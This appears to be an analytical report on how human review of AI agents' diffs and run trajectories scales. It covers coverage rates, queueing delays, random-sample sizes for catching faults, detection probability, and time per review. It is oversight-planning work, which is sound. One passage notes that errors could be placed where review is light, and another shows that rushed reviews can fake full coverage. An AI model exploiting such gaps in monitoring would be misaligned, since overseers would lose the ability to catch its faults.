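| Minutes per item | Minutes needed per day | Items reviewed per day | Coverage | Reviewers needed for full coverage |
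|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (Google's median, the wrong figure to use) | 8,000 | 600 | 30% | 34 |
| 26 (estimated mean for a code change) | 52,000 | 92 | 4.6% | 217 |
| 205 (estimate for reading an average failed run) | 410,000 | 12 | 0.6% | 1,709 |

At a mean of 26 minutes, the 600 reviews in the first row would be a day's work for 65 reviewers.

The 4.6% and 0.6% figures are only as accurate as the estimated times used to calculate them. The assumed four hours of review a day is also high, since developers in most surveys report three to five hours a week. The next table shows the 26-minute case with different inputs.

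| Change to the 26-minute case | Coverage |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6% |
| 20 reviewers | 9.2% |
| Four hours of review per person per week | 0.9% |
| Mean of 18 minutes, the lower estimate | 6.7% |
| 3.1 times the items and 1.5 times the reviewers, as at the company that tripled its pull requests | 2.2% |
| Reviewers read the diff and the whole trajectory (231 minutes) | 0.5% |

Halving the minutes per item raises coverage as much as doubling the staff, but neither change gets the team close to reviewing most of the work. The team would need 109 reviewers to cover half of the 2,000 items, or ten reviewers who averaged 2.4 minutes per item.

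A hypothetical company might run 30,000 agents at once, about the number that Anthropic reported in September 2026. How many trajectories it would need to review each day also depends on how long each run lasts. If every run lasts a day, 30,000 finish daily, and reading them at 205 minutes each would take about 25,600 people working four hours a day. If every run lasts an hour and the agents work around the clock, 720,000 finish daily, and the company would need 615,000 reviewers. Hour-long runs would probably leave much shorter records, so the second figure is likely far too high. Neither figure is an estimate of Anthropic's own needs.

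### Coverage by item and by line

A team that skips long diffs can review a larger share of items without reading more code. Suppose the 2,000 items are 1,500 diffs of 10 lines and 500 diffs of 290 lines. At the PSP's rate of 200 lines an hour, plus two minutes of set-up per diff, a short diff takes 5 minutes and a long one takes 89, and the mean is 26.

| What the team reviews in 2,400 minutes | Diffs reviewed | Coverage by item | Coverage by line |
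|---|---|---|---|
| Only short diffs | 480 | 24% | 3.0% |
| A random mix | 92 | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| Only long diffs | 27 | 1.3% | 4.9% |

The team that reviews only short diffs reviews five times as many items as the team reviewing the random mix, but reads about a third fewer lines because it spends more of the day on set-up.

The gap could be even wider in practice. On the curve fitted to Google's reviewing times, a team that did the quickest reviews first could finish about 60% of the items in 2,400 minutes, but less than 5% of the day's reviewing work. It would finish every item that takes less than about six and a half minutes. A team that reports coverage by item should also explain how it chose what to review.

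### When every item needs a review

If nothing can merge without review, unreviewed diffs form a queue. On the first day, 2,000 diffs arrive and the team reviews 92, its daily limit, which leaves 1,908. After a five-day week, the backlog is about 9,500 diffs, which would take the whole team 103 working days to clear even if no more arrived. As Bhati notes, requiring people to read every line limits agents' output to what people can review.

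Queues also form when a team has enough time on average. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard result from queueing theory to people who review AI output:

```
mean wait = load / (1 − load) × (1 + c²) / 2 × mean minutes per item
```

Load is the reviewing time that incoming work needs divided by the reviewing time available. In the example of 2,000 diffs, it is 52,000 ÷ 2,400, or about 22. The formula applies only when load is below 1, because at 1 or above the wait keeps growing. c² measures how much reviewing times vary, and equals their variance divided by the square of their mean. It is 0 if every review takes the same time, and about 2 for the mix of 5-minute and 89-minute diffs.

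The next table applies the formula to one reviewer with their own queue, first assuming every diff takes 26 minutes and then using the mix. The waits include only minutes when the reviewer is available to review.

| Load | Mean wait if every review takes 26 minutes | Mean wait with the mix |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13 minutes | 38 minutes |
| 80% | 52 minutes | 154 minutes |
| 90% | 117 minutes | 346 minutes |
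| 95% | 247 minutes | 730 minutes |

At a load of 90%, the average diff in the mix waits nearly a day and a half for a reviewer who has four hours a day for review. The waits are three times as long as they would be if every review took 26 minutes, although the total work would be the same.

The reason is that a new diff is more likely to arrive during a long review than a short one. Only a quarter of diffs are long, but they take up 86% of the reviewer's time. When someone submits a diff while the reviewer is busy, the current review has an average of 38 minutes left. If every review took 26 minutes, the average would be 13 minutes.

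A few extremely long reviews matter even more. On the curve fitted to Google's data, the mean wait at 80% load would be more than 37 hours of reviewing time, but about four hours if no review lasted longer than eight. The accuracy of any predicted wait therefore depends on the longest reviews, which activity logs measure least reliably.

The formula treats the reviewing staff as a single server that handles one item at a time. Items would usually wait less in one queue shared by ten reviewers than in ten separate queues, because one long review leaves nine people free to take the next item. The formula also assumes that items arrive at random moments. Bartolucci and Vivo acknowledge that queues are longer when work arrives in bursts, as it would if the agents all finished overnight.

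Missed errors can add to the workload if the reviewers also have to repair them. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's simulations, a review takes half an hour, but 15% of tasks come back for repairs, so the average task takes 51 minutes of staff time. A team that planned for 30 minutes per task would finish far fewer tasks than it expected.

### Less scrutiny in a longer queue

Bartolucci and Vivo also model how a reviewer might respond to a long queue. Their reviewer glances at each item, estimates the chance that it contains an error, and reads it properly only if that chance is above a threshold. Each minute spent on one item delays all the others, so the threshold rises as the queue gets busier. In their example, making risky items more common raises the threshold from about 11% to 33%, so the reviewer passes an item unread even if it has a 30% chance of being wrong. They calculated this for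 a rational reviewer using invented numbers and did not observe real reviewers.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their effort on inline comments fell by 22%. Over the same period, approval rates for pull requests written by people in the same repositories fell, and the median size of agents' pull requests stayed about the same.

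The time until a review also grew about 3.5-fold, which the researchers take as a sign that reviewers had longer queues and inspected each change less. However, this is elapsed time, and comments are only a rough measure of attention. Reviewers may also have learned which of an agent's changes were safe to approve quickly.

A team under pressure can rush its reviews and seem to have reached full coverage. If the ten reviewers spent 72 seconds on each of the 2,000 diffs, they would clear the queue every day and the formula would give 100%.

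### How many random reviews find a problem

A team that can review only a small share of the work can still learn a lot from it if it chooses the items at random. Let r be the share of items with a problem. If reviewers notice every problem in the items they read, each random item has a chance of 1 − r of producing no finding, and n items have a chance of (1 − r)ⁿ of producing none. To have a chance D of at least one finding, the team needs:

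```
n = ln(1 − D) / ln(1 − r), rounded up
```

For D = 90% and r = 5%, n is 44.9, which rounds up to 45 reviews. Bodkin and colleagues give the same number in a table for their comprehension audits, where a "failure" means the people responsible for a piece of work can't explain it.

| Share of items that fail | Reviews for a 50% chance | Reviews for a 90% chance | Reviews for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
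| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

The formula reproduces all nine entries, including one that looks like a rounding error. At a failure rate of 25%, a 90% chance needs nine audits because eight give a chance of only 89.99%.

GAO's *Financial Audit Manual Volume 1* (2026), the guide for audits of US federal agencies, also gives a sample size of 45 for testing whether staff follow a procedure. If none of the 45 items shows a deviation, the auditor can be 90% confident that the rate of deviations is no higher than 5%. The auditor has to start with 78 items to allow for one deviation, or 105 to allow for two.

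Reviewers need much larger samples to find rarer problems. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), which proposes a way to audit AI research agents, uses the same calculation for a 99% chance of finding at least one problem. That takes 90 checks if problems occur at a rate of 5%, 228 at 2% and 459 at 1%.

### Reviewers who miss problems

All these numbers assume that a reviewer who reads a faulty item will notice the fault. PSP programmers missed close to half of the known defects even at the recommended speed. If p is the detection probability, a random item produces a finding only when it has a problem and the reviewer notices it, which has a chance of r × p:

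```
n = ln(1 − D) / ln(1 − r × p), rounded up
```

With r = 5% and p = 0.5, a 90% chance of at least one finding takes 91 reviews, compared with 45 when p = 1. Veterinary surveys use the same calculation because blood tests miss some infected animals. *Lumpy skin disease epidemiological report IV* gives a sample size of 106 herds for 95% confidence of detecting a disease present in 3.5% of herds, using a test that detects 80% of cases. The formula gives the same number.

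| Share of items with a problem | Reviewers notice all | Reviewers notice half | Reviewers notice a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9 | 18 | 91 |
| 10% | 22 | 45 | 230 |
| 5% | 45 | 91 | 460 |
| 1% | 230 | 460 | 2,302 |

Each entry is the number of random reviews needed for a 90% chance of at least one finding. The ten reviewers can read 92 diffs a day at 26 minutes each, so 91 diffs would take them one day. At 205 minutes per trajectory, 91 trajectories would take them almost eight days.

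A day of review that finds no problems is only weak evidence that there are none. If a random sample of n items contains no problems, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at 95% confidence. *Baseline molecular surveillance of monkeypox virus in wildlife and exotic animals* would apply this rule if none of its 1,248 animal samples tested positive, for an upper limit of 0.24%. For 92 diffs, the limit is 3.3%. If reviewers notice only half of the problems, the limit doubles to 6.5%, or up to 130 faulty diffs among the day's 2,000. Ruling out problems would take a perfect test of every item, as *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* explains for animal disease.

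The formula also assumes that faults occur independently. Agents that share a prompt or a model may repeat the same mistake, so ten diffs from one agent can reveal less than ten from ten agents. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* corrects for similarity between animals in the same herd by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (b − 1) × ρ, where b is the number of items taken from each group and ρ runs from 0, if items in a group are no more alike than items from different groups, to 1, if they are identical. With ten diffs per agent and a ρ of 0.2, the multiplier is 2.8, and the 91 reviews become 255. The 0.2 is only an illustration, since ρ for agents' faults would have to be measured.

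Reviewers also have to keep the sample random after drawing it. They may want to swap a huge trajectory for a shorter one, but that could bias the sample because the longer run may be more likely to contain a problem. GAO tells auditors to count a selected item as a deviation if they can't examine it by any suitable method. A team could apply the same rule to runs that nobody has time to finish reviewing.

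### One of many faults, or the only one

A team can have a 90% chance of finding at least one faulty diff and still miss almost all of them. If 5% of the 2,000 daily diffs are faulty, there are 100 faulty diffs a day. The team reviews 92 diffs at random, which include about 4.6 faulty ones, and notices half of those. It catches about 2.3 faulty diffs a day and misses the other 98 or so.

Reviewing only some of the work can be enough to learn that something is wrong with the process. Bodkin and colleagues treat one failed audit as a reason to look more closely at the rest. If an agent keeps making the same kind of mistake, a team that finds one case can search for the others.

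Reviewing a small sample isn't enough when a single item could do serious harm. If one of the 2,000 diffs copies the shop's database password into a log file, the chance of catching it is the coverage times the detection probability, or 4.6% × 0.5 = 2.3%. The chance of catching one bad trajectory is 0.3%. Reviewing every diff once would still catch the bad one only 50% of the time, because the reviewer might miss the problem. A 90% chance would require four independent reviews of every diff, which would take 867 reviewers.

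Choosing items by risk can catch many more faulty ones. Suppose a tool marks 200 of the 2,000 diffs, including half of the 100 faulty ones. A quarter of the marked diffs are then faulty, so reviewing 92 of them would catch about 11.5 faulty diffs instead of 2.3. The chance of catching a single bad diff also rises fivefold, to 11.5%, if the tool is as likely to mark that diff as any other faulty one.

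But the team would learn nothing about the 1,800 diffs that the tool did not mark. GAO's manual warns auditors not to project results from hand-picked items to items they didn't test. It allows auditors to pick the items that worry them and draw a random sample from the rest. Random checks also make it harder to hide a problem on purpose. Bartolucci and Vivo point out that anyone who learns which cases receive little review can place errors there.

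### Many quick reviews or a few slow ones

The calculations so far have treated the detection probability as fixed, but it depends on how long reviewers read. Suppose the chance of noticing a problem after t minutes of reading is:

```
p(t) = 1 − exp(−t / 20)
```

A reviewer would notice 22% of problems after 5 minutes, 63% after 20 and 95% after 60, so each extra minute adds less than the one before. Bartolucci and Vivo also assume a curve of this type, and it fits the results of the time-pressure experiments. However, the 20-minute time constant is invented, and no study has measured such a curve for agents' diffs.

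If each review also needs five minutes of set-up, a reviewer completes 60 ÷ (5 + t) reviews an hour, and the number of problems caught per hour is:

```
catches per hour = 60 / (5 + t) × r × (1 − exp(−t / 20))
```

This is highest when t is about 12.7 minutes. The table shows results for the team with 2,400 minutes a day and 100 faulty diffs among 2,000.

| Reading time per diff | Diffs reviewed per day | Share of problems noticed in reviewed diffs | Faulty diffs caught per day |
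|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 343 | 10% | 1.6 |
| 5 minutes | 240 | 22% | 2.7 |
| 13 minutes | 133 | 48% | 3.2 |
| 21 minutes | 92 | 65% | 3.0 |
| 40 minutes | 53 | 86% | 2.3 |
| 60 minutes | 37 | 95% | 1.8 |

The team catches the most problems overall when it notices fewer than half of those in the diffs it reads. It would catch more in each diff by reading for longer, but it catches even more by spending that time on a diff nobody has opened yet. Any reading time from about 7 to 24 minutes per diff gives at least 90% of the maximum, so the team gains little by finding the exact optimum. It loses far more when reads are very short, because set-up takes up most of the day, or very long, because reviewers find very little in the last minutes on each diff.

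Very short reviews are wasteful because of set-up time. If there were no set-up, the best strategy under the formula would be to glance at as many diffs as possible, but 20 minutes of set-up raises the best reading time to about 23 minutes.

The 13 minutes depends on several assumptions that often fail:

- **Problems can come to light early.** In the voucher example, most of the 25 minutes went on checks outside the diff. If nobody could notice a problem in the first 20 minutes and the same curve started from there, the best reading time would be about 45 minutes. A team that stopped after 13 would catch nothing.
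- **All problems matter equally.** Quick reviews may mostly catch obvious slips. If the serious faults take longer to find, a team that maximises its number of catches will miss the ones it most needs to find.
- **There is more work than the team can read.** With only 100 diffs a day, the ten reviewers have 24 minutes for each. They can cover everything and should use all 19 minutes that remain after set-up.
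- **Findings take no extra time.** In practice, reviewers write comments, dismiss false alarms and check the author's repairs.

Thirteen-minute reviews may suit a team that samples agents' work to estimate how often they make mistakes or to find as many mistakes as it can. They are too short for approving a particular diff, since the reviewer would miss more than half of its problems. A team that does both could use quick random reviews for most of the work and reserve some of its 2,400 minutes a day for the few changes that could do serious damage. If it spent half of that time on hour-long reviews, it could give 18 diffs a 95% chance of detection under the assumed curve and use the other half for about 67 quick reviews.
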